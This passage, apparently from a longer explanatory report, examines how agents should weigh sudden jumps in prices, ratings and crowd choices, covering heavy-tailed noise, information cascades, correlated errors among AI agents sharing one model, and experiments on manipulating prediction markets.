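An agent can protect itself against an unnoticed rise in noise by treating the noise variance as uncertain. Suppose the value it is estimating has a variance of 4, as before, and the agent allows a 10% chance that today's noise variance is 12 instead of 4. After a surprise of 6, it puts the probability that the noise variance is still 4 at 81% and raises its estimate by 2.7. After a surprise of 12, that probability is only 12%, and the agent raises its estimate by 3.4, which is only a quarter more even though the surprise is twice as large.

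Mixing many possible variances this way, instead of two, can produce a distribution with heavy tails, in which extreme values are much more common than under the bell curve. With such a distribution, an observation can have less and less influence on an estimate as it becomes more extreme. Dawid (1973) gave conditions for this in *Posterior Expectations for Large Observations*. O'Hagan later developed this work, and *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews about 50 years of results.

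Two sources of information, such as an agent's prior belief and a new observation, can conflict. If both follow a bell curve, the usual formula gives an estimate between them, however far apart they are, and neither source may support that estimate. With heavy-tailed distributions, the estimate typically moves towards one source as the conflict grows, and the other loses some or all of its influence.

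The Student-t distribution, a common heavy-tailed alternative to the bell curve, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that value follows a bell curve with a variance of 4, while the noise follows a Student-t distribution with a variance of 12 and only three degrees of freedom, which makes its tails very heavy.

| Surprise | Change in estimate, bell-curve noise | Change in estimate, heavy-tailed noise | Change in estimate, heavy-tailed value |
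|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The last column swaps the two distributions, so value has the heavy tails and the larger variance. The agent then attributes nearly all of an extreme surprise to value. In both columns with heavy tails, as with the wild rumours and dramatic news, the best explanation for an extreme observation is whichever source is more prone to extremes. If value and noise both have heavy tails, the agent may have two separate plausible answers, and a single estimate between them would be misleading.

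O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that the existing proofs cover much simpler models than statisticians routinely use. The proofs also take each distribution as given, but traders in a market choose the size of their orders, so the tails depend partly on strategy.

*When large trades are not (automatically) news* (Çetin, Lin and Livieri, 2026) models an order book in which dealers see only total orders, as in Kyle's model, but uninformed orders follow a Student-t distribution. With heavier tails, a wider range of large orders could plausibly be sales for cash or similar needs, so dealers respond less to size and learn about fundamental value more slowly. Extreme enough orders can still become informative again.

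The reason is that informed traders also place very large orders in this model. They don't mind risk, and the price rises more and more slowly as an order gets larger, so a trader who knows that the asset is worth close to its maximum buys a great deal. For large x, the probability of an informed order larger than x falls more slowly than 1/x², while the probability of an uninformed order that large falls faster. The largest orders therefore come mostly from informed traders, however heavy-tailed the model allows uninformed orders to be.

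That conclusion depends on traders considering only one round at a time. Kyle's insider plans ahead and spreads its orders out to avoid attention, so a huge single order would be weaker evidence that the trader is informed. Çetin and colleagues leave repeated trading for future work, although they cite research in which informed traders choose large orders even when they could split them. Their data on Apple shares fit the model in two respects. The size at which orders start to look informed is larger, and the gap between bid and ask prices stays wide after large trades.

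A good estimate of the average number of informed traders may not be enough to interpret a large price move. *A Limit Order Market with Uncertain Informed Trading Participation* (Çetin and Lin, 2026) shows that the price impact of very large orders depends on the whole distribution of the number of informed traders. For example, a market that always has two informed traders has the same average as one that is equally likely to have none or four, but the largest orders can move prices differently in the two markets.

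### Jumps that reveal old information

A price may jump because traders suddenly discover what others already knew, rather than because others have just learned something. *Rational Asset-Price Movements without News* (Romer, 1993) argues that trading can reveal information and cause an important share of price movements, without outside news or irrational behaviour. One of its two models relies on uncertainty about the quality of other investors' information, and the other on information dispersed among many investors who face small costs of trading.

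Grossman and Stiglitz's demand formula illustrates how a small trade could reveal the quality of others' information. A trader who is confident about an asset needs only a small discount to buy more of it. Suppose that each trader must absorb an extra 0.1 units from a sale that everyone knows is unrelated to the asset's value, and that the risk aversion parameter is 1. The price falls by 0.05 if the traders' remaining uncertainty has a variance of 0.5, and by 0.2 if the variance is 2. A fall of 0.2 where others expected 0.05 would suggest that the buyers know less than everyone had assumed. Traders who had relied on the old price would have reason to revise their estimates, possibly by far more than 0.2.

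This inference works only if confidence reflects knowledge. The noise traders in Banerjee and Green's main model are as confident as informed traders, so an observer would learn nothing about the quality of their signal from how they absorb a sale.

Romer offers this kind of revelation as a possible explanation of the October 1987 crash. Robert Shiller's survey, *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash*, drew nearly 1,000 responses from investors and found that no news story or rumour from that day or the preceding weekend accounted for their behaviour. The absence of news fits Romer's account, but it also fits Gennotte and Leland's, in which traders mistook hedging for informed selling. An agent watching the fall should trust the new price more than the old one if traders are correcting an earlier mistake, as in Romer's account, but not if the fall is itself largely a mistake,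 as in Gennotte and Leland's. The agent can't distinguish the two by the absence of a quick recovery, since the price could stay low under either.

Jumps can also occur because the amount of noise can depend on the price itself. Demange (2009), in *Information revelation in a security market*, considers a market in which nobody knows how many ordinary investors will take part, or how much risk they will accept. These investors don't try to learn from the price. They buy in proportion to the gap between the asset's average value and its price, and they also trade to hedge other risks.

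If the proportion is uncertain, a larger gap makes their total orders harder to predict. Suppose the proportion has a standard deviation of 0.2. When the price is 5 below average value, this uncertainty adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 × 0.2 = 1 to their orders. When the price is only 1 below, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, so its variance is 1/25 as large.

Two prices can then balance supply and demand in the same circumstances. At one, investors trade heavily to insure themselves, and the noise from their trades keeps the price from revealing much. Speculators who study prices therefore worry little about trading against someone better informed, which keeps trading heavy. At the other price, ordinary investors trade little, so most orders come from informed traders. Speculators are then reluctant to trade, and the price reveals much more. A small change in circumstances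 can move the market from one price to the other, even though no trader follows a rule of buying as the price rises and selling as it falls.

An agent watching such a market can learn more from trading volume than from the size of the jump. A jump to a price at which ordinary investors have almost stopped trading would deserve more belief than an equally large jump on heavy trading. Papadimitriou's model doesn't support such a simple rule, because volume in that model first falls and then rises as the price goes up. The agent would need to know why people normally trade in that market before treating a low-volume jump as well informed.

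## When many agents shift together, how much evidence is that?

A jump in a shared signal often consists of many agents changing their choices within a short time. How much evidence that provides depends on how far each agent relied on its own facts and how far on the other agents or a source they all share. If 50 purchasing agents drop the same supplier in one week, their decisions may amount to close to one piece of evidence against it rather than 50.

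### How a cascade forms

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person works out that the first one's tip favoured A, which cancels her own, so she relies on the 51% and also picks A. The third person knows that the second would have picked A whatever her tip, so he learns nothing from her choice and picks A for the same reason she did. The same reasoning applies to everyone after him, so all 100 people end up in A.

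Joining in does the second person no harm, but it harms everyone after her. If she had followed her own tip, the third person would have seen one tip each way, added his own and gone to B. Banerjee calls this harm a herd externality, and shows that people might all agree in advance to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

Economists call such a run of choices an information cascade. Each agent in it rationally ignores its own information and copies its predecessors. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often cascades lead agents to the wrong choice. In its simplest model, agents decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each agent sees the earlier choices but not the reasons for them, and gets a private signal that is right with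 probability p. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the agent tosses a coin.

Suppose p = 0.7 and the first agent follows its signal and adopts. The second agent also adopts if its signal is good. If its signal is bad, the two signals cancel and it flips a coin to decide. Two adoptions in a row therefore have a probability of 0.595 when the thing is good and 0.195 when it is bad, a likelihood ratio of about 3.05. If the third agent's signal is bad, that is 7 to 3 evidence against adopting, but the odds are still about 1.3 to 1 in favour. It therefore adopts whatever its signal. The fourth agent learns nothing from this choice, so it also adopts whatever its signal, as does every agent after it.

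If the first two agents disagree, their choices cancel and the third agent is in the first one's position. That can't go on for long:

| Agents so far | Cascade on the right answer | Cascade on the wrong answer | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0.04% |

In the long run, the chance of a wrong cascade is:

(2 − p)(1 − p) ÷ (2 × (1 − p + p²)) = 0.39 ÷ 1.58 ≈ 25%

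This formula doesn't include the number of followers, so an onlooker should be 75% sure that they are right whether ten agents have adopted or ten million. The crowd is stronger evidence than one independent opinion (a likelihood ratio of 2.3) but weaker than two that agree (5.4). If 21 agents had each acted on their own signals without seeing the others, their majority would be right 97% of the time.

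Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a cascade can form when agents see only a running total of adoptions minus rejections, so a sales counter on a product page can start one, just as a queue outside a restaurant can. The coarseness of the choices matters more. A yes-or-no decision hides how close the agent came to deciding otherwise, and Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by Lee (1991) showing that behaviour generally settles on the right answer when agents can choose from a continuous range. Fifty agents that each publish an estimated failure rate for the supplier therefore reveal much more than 50 that each simply buy or don't.

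The strength of the evidence also depends on who moved first. If the best-informed agent chooses first and the others know it is the best informed, even the second agent ignores its own signal, and the whole group repeats one agent's opinion. Later agents would do better if the first agent were slightly less accurate than the others, because the second agent would then use its own signal and later agents could learn from its choice.

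### Why everyone can change their minds at once

Unlike most kinds of conformity, a cascade doesn't grow stronger as more people join, because the later arrivals add no evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that a public announcement can break a cascade of any length, even if the announcement is less informative than one agent's private signal.

Suppose a million agents have adopted, and a trade magazine then publishes a poor review. Such reviews are right only 60% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5 against adopting, and the odds in favour fall from 3.05 to 2.03. For the next agent, a bad signal now tips the evidence slightly against adopting, so it rejects. With a good signal it still adopts, so its choice again reveals its signal. Two rejections in a row are enough to start a cascade of rejections. The crowd has about a 28% chance of ending up reversed.

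If it does, the new consensus has a 73% chance of being right, compared with 75% for the old one. A million agents have swapped one fairly weak opinion for its opposite because of one mediocre review and two private signals. Someone who saw only the size of the reversal would think that somebody had found decisive evidence.

Bikhchandani and colleagues add that agents may abandon a cascade merely because they suspect that circumstances have changed, even when nothing has. They also mention a New Mexico village where farmers took up a new hybrid maize after 1945 because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. Sixty per cent were growing it by 1947, but only 3% were two years later, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. The reversal had a real reason, but any farmer could have discovered it by eating the first harvest.

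Because cascades are fragile, new public information can overturn a wrong one. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when private signals are right 75% of the time, the chance of being in the right cascade after 1,000 agents is 81% without public information, 86% with an average of one public signal per 1,000 agents, and 98% with ten.

### Why a moving price usually prevents cascades

In both models, adopting costs the same however many others have adopted, but a share gets more expensive as people buy it. Avery and Zemsky (1998) showed that this price adjustment is enough to prevent cascades in the simplest kind of market. *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market*, by Cipriani and Guarino, gives a version that is easy to follow with numbers.

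Suppose an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and each trader's private signal is right 70% of the time. Two traders buy. A third trader, who has a bad signal, knows the first two had good ones and so values the asset at 70. If the price is fixed at 50, this trader buys and a cascade begins. If dealers instead raise the price after each purchase to reflect what the purchase reveals, the price goes to 70 and then to 84.5, so the third trader sells. With a good signal, the third trader would value the asset at 92.7 and buy.

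The price already includes everything that earlier trades revealed, so a trader's only advantage is its own signal. Vives (2009), in *Price and information dynamics in financial markets*, argues that traders would therefore not all ignore their signals. If they did, trades would reveal nothing and the price would stay at the value expected from public information, so any trader could profit by using its signal.

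Cascades can return when traders know something that dealers don't. Avery and Zemsky considered uncertainty about whether anything has happened at all. Suppose an asset is worth 50 on most days, but one day in ten an event makes it worth 0 or 100. On those days, half the traders know that there has been an event and have a signal about its direction that is right 70% of the time. All other traders buy or sell at random, and dealers can't tell what sort of day it is. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out the gap between bid and ask prices.)

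After three purchases in a row, dealers still think there is an 89% chance of an ordinary day, so the price is only 53. Informed traders know that it isn't an ordinary day. After seeing the three purchases, even those with bad signals value the asset at 59, so all informed traders now buy. Four more purchases contain no information about whether the event was good or bad, but they lift the price to 60.5 because they raise dealers' estimate of the chance that there was an event from 11% to 39%. The price is then too high for traders with bad signals, who go back to selling, and the herding ends.

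In this example the herding is brief and dealers correct for it. Avery and Zemsky found that larger distortions also require uncertainty about how many traders are well informed. A run of copied purchases then looks like steady buying in a well-informed market, and the price can climb well beyond what the evidence supports before it falls back. Vives also describes a model by Park and Sabourian (2006) in which the asset has three possible values. In that model, herding can occur if there is enough noise and traders think the extreme values are more likely than the middle one.

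How often traders herd in real markets is hard to measure because nobody can observe their private signals. In *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Cipriani and Guarino fitted a model with event uncertainty to the 1995 trades in one American company, Ashland. On days with an event, an average of 2% of informed traders bought against their own signals and 4% sold against them. On a minority of those days, the proportion was above 10%. They estimate that herding moved the price away from its efficient level by an average of 4% of the asset's expected value. That is a large effect for so few traders, but the estimate comes from one stock in one year and depends on the model being right.

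### What people do in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher knows each person's private signal and can see who ignores it. Anderson and Holt (1997) had groups of six people guess in turn which of two urns they were drawing from. Each person heard the earlier guesses and privately saw one ball, which pointed to the right urn two times in three. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses made them possible. *Information Cascades* (Hung and Plott, 2001) repeated the experiment and also tried rewarding people for conforming to others' reports, which again produced substantial cascades.

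Cipriani and Guarino recruited 216 students in New York and London for a laboratory market. In groups of twelve, the students took turns to buy, sell or do nothing, each after drawing a coloured chip that was right 70% of the time. The informative cases are those where earlier trades leaned clearly one way and the trader's own chip pointed the other.

| | Price fixed at 50 | Price moves with trades | Price moves, earlier trades hidden |
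|---|---|---|---|
| Occasions | 58 | 66 | 70 |
| Traded against own signal, with the crowd | 52% | 12% | 24% |
| Did not trade | 26% | 42% | 33% |
| Followed own signal | 22% | 46% | 43% |

As the theory predicts, a moving price cut herding by about three quarters, to 12%. Even that 12% may not be imitation, because the rate was 24% among people who couldn't see what anyone else had done. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

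The theory did less well in other respects. It predicts that traders facing a moving price will always act on their signals, but many chose not to trade, especially when the price was near 0 or 100. Some traders, whom Cipriani and Guarino call contrarians, did the opposite of herding. When the price was already high or low and the trader's signal agreed with it, 19% of decisions went against both the signal and the market. Contrarian trades pull the price back towards the middle, so a price can move too little as well as too much. At the end of a round, the price was on average 12 points from where fully rational trading would have put it.

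Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, got similar results online with more than 6,400 people, including 267 consultants from an international firm. The moving price prevented herding, but contrarians distorted the price, and it rarely reached the asset's true value even after 20 decisions.

In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Cipriani and Guarino (2008) tested how event uncertainty affects trading by financial professionals. Herding was rare when theory ruled it out. When traders couldn't be sure that an event had occurred, herding became more common, though by less than the theory predicts, and contrarian trading disappeared. This suggests that an agent has better grounds for suspecting herding in a run of purchases when it is unclear whether there is any news than when everyone knows there is some.

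### Agreement without copying

Agents can also agree because they share sources, training or habits. Their errors are then correlated even if none of them copied another, so counting the agents that agree exaggerates the evidence in much the same way.

Suppose n agents each estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance s², and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ. The error in their average then has this variance:

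s² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

With m independent agents it would be s² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 20 agents with a correlation of 0.5, this is 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9.

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

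The effective number of agents never exceeds 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them, however many agents there are. At a correlation of 0.5, going from 20 agents to 1,000 adds almost nothing. Even at 0.1, 1,000 agents count as fewer than ten independent ones.

An observer can use the effective number in the formula for revising an estimate after a surprise. Suppose the quantity has a variance of 4, each agent's error also has a variance of 4, and the average of 20 agents' estimates is 3 higher than expected. If the errors are independent, the average has a noise variance of 0.2, and the observer should raise its own estimate by 2.9. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the noise variance is 2.1, and the observer should raise its estimate by 2.0.

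In the formula, ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors, not between their answers. Twenty competent agents will usually agree because they are all correct, and that is no reason to discount them. To estimate ρ, an observer needs past cases where the correct answer is known, to check whether the agents tended to err at the same time and in the same direction.

For yes-or-no answers, the way the correlation arises matters too. Suppose 20 agents are each right 70% of the time. On half of all questions they all take their answer from one common source, and on the other half each works alone, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.5. If all 20 agree, they almost certainly used the common source, because 20 agents working alone would hardly ever be unanimous. The likelihood ratio is 2.3, the same as for a single agent. If 15 say yes and 5 say no, they must have worked alone, and the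 likelihood ratio is about 4,800, so the split vote is much stronger evidence than the unanimous one.

### One model behind many agents

Copies of one language model share their training, so they tend to interpret the same facts in the same way. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 agents, built on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each chose a haulier every day for 30 days. On the first day, no agent could see what the others were doing, yet 34 to 38 of the 50 GPT agents chose the same haulier from a list of 20. Random choice would have given each haulier an average of 2.5 requests. Ezaki and colleagues remark that such agents share a prior instead of observing one another, so they converge before any of them could have copied another.

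The agents may have been right to choose the popular haulier, which combined a low price with high reliability. The Claude and Gemini agents also chose it more often than any other. But when 36 agents read the same list in the same way, their agreement gives an onlooker little more evidence than the first agent's choice did. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee variety either. When the researchers divided the shippers among the three companies' models, they found no clearly detectable effect on how concentrated the market became.

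Agents' choices did spread out once the favourite haulier ran out of lorries and raised its prices. Agents then tried others, including newcomers without ratings. Concentration fell by a third when agents were told how much capacity each haulier had left. Nothing similar limits agreement with a rating or a majority view, because agreeing doesn't get harder as more agents agree.

A shared data feed can make otherwise unrelated agents shift together. If 20 trading agents read one news service and it publishes a false headline, all 20 may sell within seconds. The correlation between their errors is then close to 1, even if it is low on most days. A shared model can have the same effect when its developer replaces it. The ready-made agents that Robinhood offers its customers run on models from two companies. If a new version of one of these models were slightly more cautious about indebted companies,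 many accounts could start selling the same shares on the same morning, without any news or communication between the agents.

An agent's usual estimate of ρ will be too low for a sudden shift of this kind. Suppose each agent's error has two parts of equal variance, one from the model they share and one from its own data, so ρ is 0.5. When the model changes overnight, only the first part changes, and every agent's opinion moves by the same amount. That move contains no information about the world, although the level of their opinions still does. An onlooker that treats the shift as 1.9 independent opinions would still give it too much weight.

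### Misjudging the crowd

All these calculations assume that the onlooker knows how the others reach their decisions. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) studies people who believe that everyone before them acted on private information alone. In the 70% example, someone who reads a cascade of ten adoptions this way becomes 99.98% sure, when they should be 75% sure. They count the earliest signals again every time a follower repeats them. The paper shows that such people can become fully confident in a wrong answer even when agents can choose from a fine range of actions, which would let rational agents eventually learn the truth.

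Even a slight mistake about why others act can mislead a whole population. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) models a large population whose members repeatedly observe a sample of other people's actions. Those actions depend on tastes or attitudes to risk as well as on beliefs. If everyone knows how tastes vary in the population, they all learn the truth. If they are even slightly wrong about it, they can all become certain of the same conclusion whatever the truth is. Each observer mistakes a little of the others' taste for information and acts on it, and the next observers take that action as further evidence. This result concerns the long run, so it is less worrying for an agent that looks at a crowd once than for agents that keep learning from one another. Frick and colleagues also found that learning is less sensitive to such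 mistakes when there are fewer things to be uncertain about.

Some of the agents may not be making judgements at all. Suppose that a fifth of the agents in the 70% example are fakes that always adopt, and that none of the others suspects it. When the thing is bad, the chance of a cascade in its favour rises from 25% to 45%. An onlooker who knew about the fakes should give such a cascade a likelihood ratio of only 1.9, which makes it weaker evidence than one honest opinion.

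Fakes have less influence when the other agents allow for them. If agents know that a fifth of the crowd are fakes who always adopt, they give each early adoption a likelihood ratio of 1.7 instead of 2.3, but a rejection keeps its full weight because a fake would never reject. Two adoptions at the start still set off a cascade, but when fakes make up more than about 31% of the crowd, it takes three. *Observational Learning with Fake Agents* (Poojary and Berry, 2020) shows that adding fakes can for this reason reduce the chance of the outcome they are meant to promote. This protection depends on knowing roughly how many fakes there are. In the blockchain records that Xiong and colleagues examined, the share of suspected fakes differed widely between blockchains.

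## Can someone move a signal on purpose, and does the distortion last?

Fake signals can sway a crowd that doesn't suspect them. Market prices should be harder to distort, because anyone who recognizes a false price can profit by trading against it. Economists disagree about how well this protection works. Much depends on whether other traders expect manipulation or mistake it for trading based on private information.

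### How a trader without information can profit

A manipulator who buys shares and then sells them tends to buy high and sell low, because buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it back down. Allen and Gale (1992) showed in *Stock-Price Manipulation* that the scheme can still make money, even if everyone else is rational, as long as others think the manipulator might be an informed trader.

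A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a trader with no information can profit by moving a price. An asset is normally worth 100, but occasionally a large investor learns that it is worth 120. That investor quietly buys at 100 and later sells part of the holding to raise cash. Three in four large buyers have this information, and the fourth knows nothing. When other traders discover that someone has bought heavily, they value the asset at ¾ × 120 + ¼ × 100 = 115. The uninformed buyer can sell at that price and make 15 a share.

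Buyers who pay 115 are acting reasonably because they break even on average, gaining 5 a share when the seller is informed and losing 15 when the seller is a manipulator. The scheme works because they can't tell the two kinds of seller apart. If informed investors never sold early, any early sale would expose a manipulator and the price would fall back to 100.

The manipulator's profit grows with the share of large buyers who are informed. If only one in four were, the price would rise to 105 and the profit would be 5. Manipulation is therefore most profitable where heavy buying usually reflects real information, which is also where an agent has the best reasons to believe a price jump.

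A false signal can also change the thing it measures. A company that treats its own falling share price as bad news may cancel a good investment, which lowers its value. In theory, a speculator who knows nothing about the company's value can therefore profit by short-selling its shares, because the company's reaction makes the lower price correct. A supplier that loses orders after a campaign of fake reviews might cut its quality checks to save money, which would make its falsely lowered rating accurate.

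### Why expected manipulators may improve a price

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They started with a market like Kyle's and added a manipulator who wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know exactly. In this model, the average target has no effect on prices because the other traders allow for it. If everyone expects manipulators to buy 500 more shares than they sell, dealers treat net buying of 500 shares as uninformative.

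The unpredictable part of the manipulator's orders acts like noise, so it leads more traders to buy information, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's market. To see the effect in numbers, take Kyle's market with the earlier values, σᵥ = 2 and σᵤ = 1,000, and let n traders each pay to learn exactly what the asset is worth. Each of them can expect to earn:

σᵥσᵤ ÷ (√n × (n + 1))

The average squared error of the price is then σᵥ² ÷ (n + 1). Suppose information costs 350. Two informed traders would earn 471 each, but a third would cut that to 289 each, so only two buy the information. If manipulators double the typical size of uninformed orders and everyone knows it, profits double for any given number of informed traders, and four can profitably buy the information.

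| Situation | Informed traders | Average squared error of the price |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulators | 2 | 1.33 |
| Manipulators whom others expect, and more traders buy information | 4 | 0.80 |
| Manipulators whom others expect, but nobody else buys information | 2 | 1.33 |
| Manipulators whom nobody expects | 2 | 4.00 |

In the last row, dealers respond to orders as strongly as they did before the manipulators arrived. The error is 4, no better than having no price at all. The theory that manipulators help therefore applies to markets where traders know roughly how much manipulation to expect and have had time to respond.

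The claim that manipulation can improve price accuracy is about averages. The blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* summarizes the argument and warns against confusing the effects of manipulation before and after the fact. The prospect of manipulation can improve accuracy because it attracts informed traders beforehand. But once everyone else has chosen their orders, a manipulator who buys more pushes the price higher. An agent looking at one particular jump therefore can't assume that informed traders have already corrected it.

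### Why laboratory experiments disagree

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) tested manipulation in a laboratory market for an asset that could pay one of three amounts. The experimenters ruled out one wrong amount for half the traders and the other wrong amount for the rest, so the traders collectively had enough information to identify the right one. Some traders also received a bonus that grew with the median trading price, which gave them a reason to push the price up. Their incentive didn't make the price less accurate, apparently because the other traders knew which way the manipulators would push and allowed for it.

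In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who watched the market without trading and had to guess whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Manipulators earned a bonus for each observer who guessed a target value, on top of their trading profits. They tried to move the price, but the observers' guesses were as accurate as before.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, changed the manipulators' incentives and got the opposite result. Eight traders each received a signal that was right two times in three. If six of the eight signals pointed to 100, a price that combined them perfectly would be 94. Forecasters watched the trading and divided a budget between the two outcomes, which showed which outcome they favoured and how confident they were. The manipulators knew the true value and had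 plenty of money to trade with. Their pay depended only on how much the forecasters put on the wrong outcome, so they had no reason to avoid trading losses.

With these manipulators present, the price stopped combining the traders' information and the forecasters were misled.

| | Hanson, Oprea and Porter | Oprea and colleagues | Deck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators' pay | Trading profit and a bonus for a high price | Trading profit and a bonus for misled observers | Only a payment for misled observers |
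| Did trading losses cost them anything? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could they leave the work to one another? | Yes | Yes | No, one was active at a time |
| Result | Price as accurate as before | Observers as accurate as before | Price uninformative, observers misled |

The last two rows before the result probably explain most of the difference. In the earlier experiments, each manipulator had to pay to push the price while all of them shared the benefit, so each would have preferred the others to do it. Deck and colleagues removed both the cost and the temptation to rely on others. They compare their manipulators to a rich terrorist who wants to cause damage and doesn't mind losing money.

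They ran only one session for each version of the experiment, and the many forecasters in a session all watched the same small group of traders, so an unusual group could have affected the result. Still, the experiments together suggest that an agent should ask what someone could gain outside the market by moving its price. If someone could influence a contract worth millions by losing $2,000 on a prediction market, the profits from correcting the price may be too small to protect it.

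Deck and colleagues also found that the manipulators mainly affected completed trades, while the waiting bids and asks remained informative. A forecaster could therefore use those bids and asks to get information that the last trade price no longer reflected.

Another experiment supports Allen and Gale's argument more directly. Veiga and Vorsatz (2010) added a robot trader that knew nothing about the asset's value, bought early and sold late. It raised average prices only when the asset's value was low and some people knew the value exactly, and it had no significant effect on the final price. The robot still made money on average while the people trading against it lost money, so a brief distortion was enough for it to profit. Manipulation can also do harm without distorting any price. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022) found that merely suspecting it can lead people to ignore good information.

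### What happened in 817 prediction markets

Historical studies of election markets, including those by Rhode and Strumpf, found that prices moved when someone manipulated them and soon returned close to their old levels. But other news arrived at the same time, and unlike in a laboratory experiment, researchers could not observe the same market without the manipulation.

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) solved this problem by randomly assigning bets, which contained no information. They chose 817 markets on Manifold, a forecasting site with around 10,000 active users, on subjects such as elections, wars, sport and AI. They bought "yes" shares in a third of the markets until the probability rose by 5 percentage points, bought "no" shares in another third until it fell by 5 points, and left the rest alone. Real news should affect the first two groups equally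 on average, so comparing them shows how much of the distortion remained.

The bets were cheap because an algorithm sets Manifold's prices and takes the other side of each trade. In the simplest case, it holds y yes shares and n no shares, sets the probability at n ÷ (n + y), and keeps n × y constant. If it holds 1,000 of each, spending about 106 units of Manifold's currency moves the probability from 50% to 55%. The buyer gets 201 yes shares that each pay 1 unit if the event happens. If the true probability is still 50%, those shares are worth 100.5 units on average, so the expected cost of the distortion is about 5 units. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units (then worth $2) to move.

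| Time after the bets | Gap between the "yes" and "no" groups | Share of the distortion reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | None |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Most of the first month's reversal happened in the first week. By day 60, 46 of the markets had settled, and the bets had no detectable effect on their final prices. In the other 771, the distortion had shrunk by 41%. The estimates become less precise with time, and the distortion remaining at day 60 could plausibly be from 3 to 8 points.

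Some markets corrected themselves faster than others:

| Type of market | Reversed within a week | Reversed within a week in other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median number of comments | 31% | 16% |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |

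Only the difference for recent trading was statistically significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign these features at random, so busy markets may have resisted distortion for some other reason. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, an average of 56 each, only 37% of the distortion disappeared in a week.

So much of the distortion may have lasted because other traders believed that the bets reflected information and revised their own estimates. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market of 11 traders with different opinions and found that about 40% of a shock reversed when the traders ignored the price, but none of it reversed when they based their beliefs entirely on the price. Another possible explanation is that many of the markets were neglected. While planning a second experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi found that only 104 markets in the "yes" and "no" groups, roughly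 one in five, had seen any trading in the 24 hours before the bet. In many of the others, perhaps nobody was paying enough attention to respond to the bet.

The second experiment tested whether real money would change the result. Manifold had introduced markets in a currency users could exchange for dollars at roughly one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi moved the price 4 points up or down at random in 110 of these markets, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down shrank from its initial 8 points but remained on every day they measured. Among markets with recent trading, 43% of the distortion reversed, compared with 51% in the first experiment, so real money produced no clear improvement. The full sample has only six days of data because Manifold announced in February 2025 that it was closing these markets.

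By contrast, Camerer (1998) found that the effect of large bets at racetracks disappeared within around 20 minutes. The odds there depend on how much money people have placed on each horse. Camerer bet on randomly chosen horses and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later. The effect was short-lived partly because the cancellation itself removed the distortion, while Rasooly and Rozzi left their bets in place. Races are also frequent and end quickly, so bettors may broadly agree on what the odds should be and have less reason to learn from a sudden change. Someone reading a market on a war or an election a year away has much less to compare the price with.

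It isn't clear how the Manifold results apply to larger markets. More traders should speed up the correction, but moving the price back also costs more, and an expensive bet may look better informed. The size of the push probably matters too. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that 5 points was small enough to seem plausible and that a much larger shock would have convinced fewer people, though they didn't test this. In a quiet market, an agent shouldn't treat a month's persistence as confirmation that a small jump was justified, because most of these random bets would have passed that test.

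### Why false ratings can last longer

Nobody earns money by correcting a rating. In the earlier example, a seller had 20 ratings averaging 4.6, and six one-star reviews lowered the average to about 3.8. If those six were fake and later honest reviews again average 4.6, it takes 190 honest reviews to raise the average to 4.5. The fakes remain in the average until the platform finds and deletes them.

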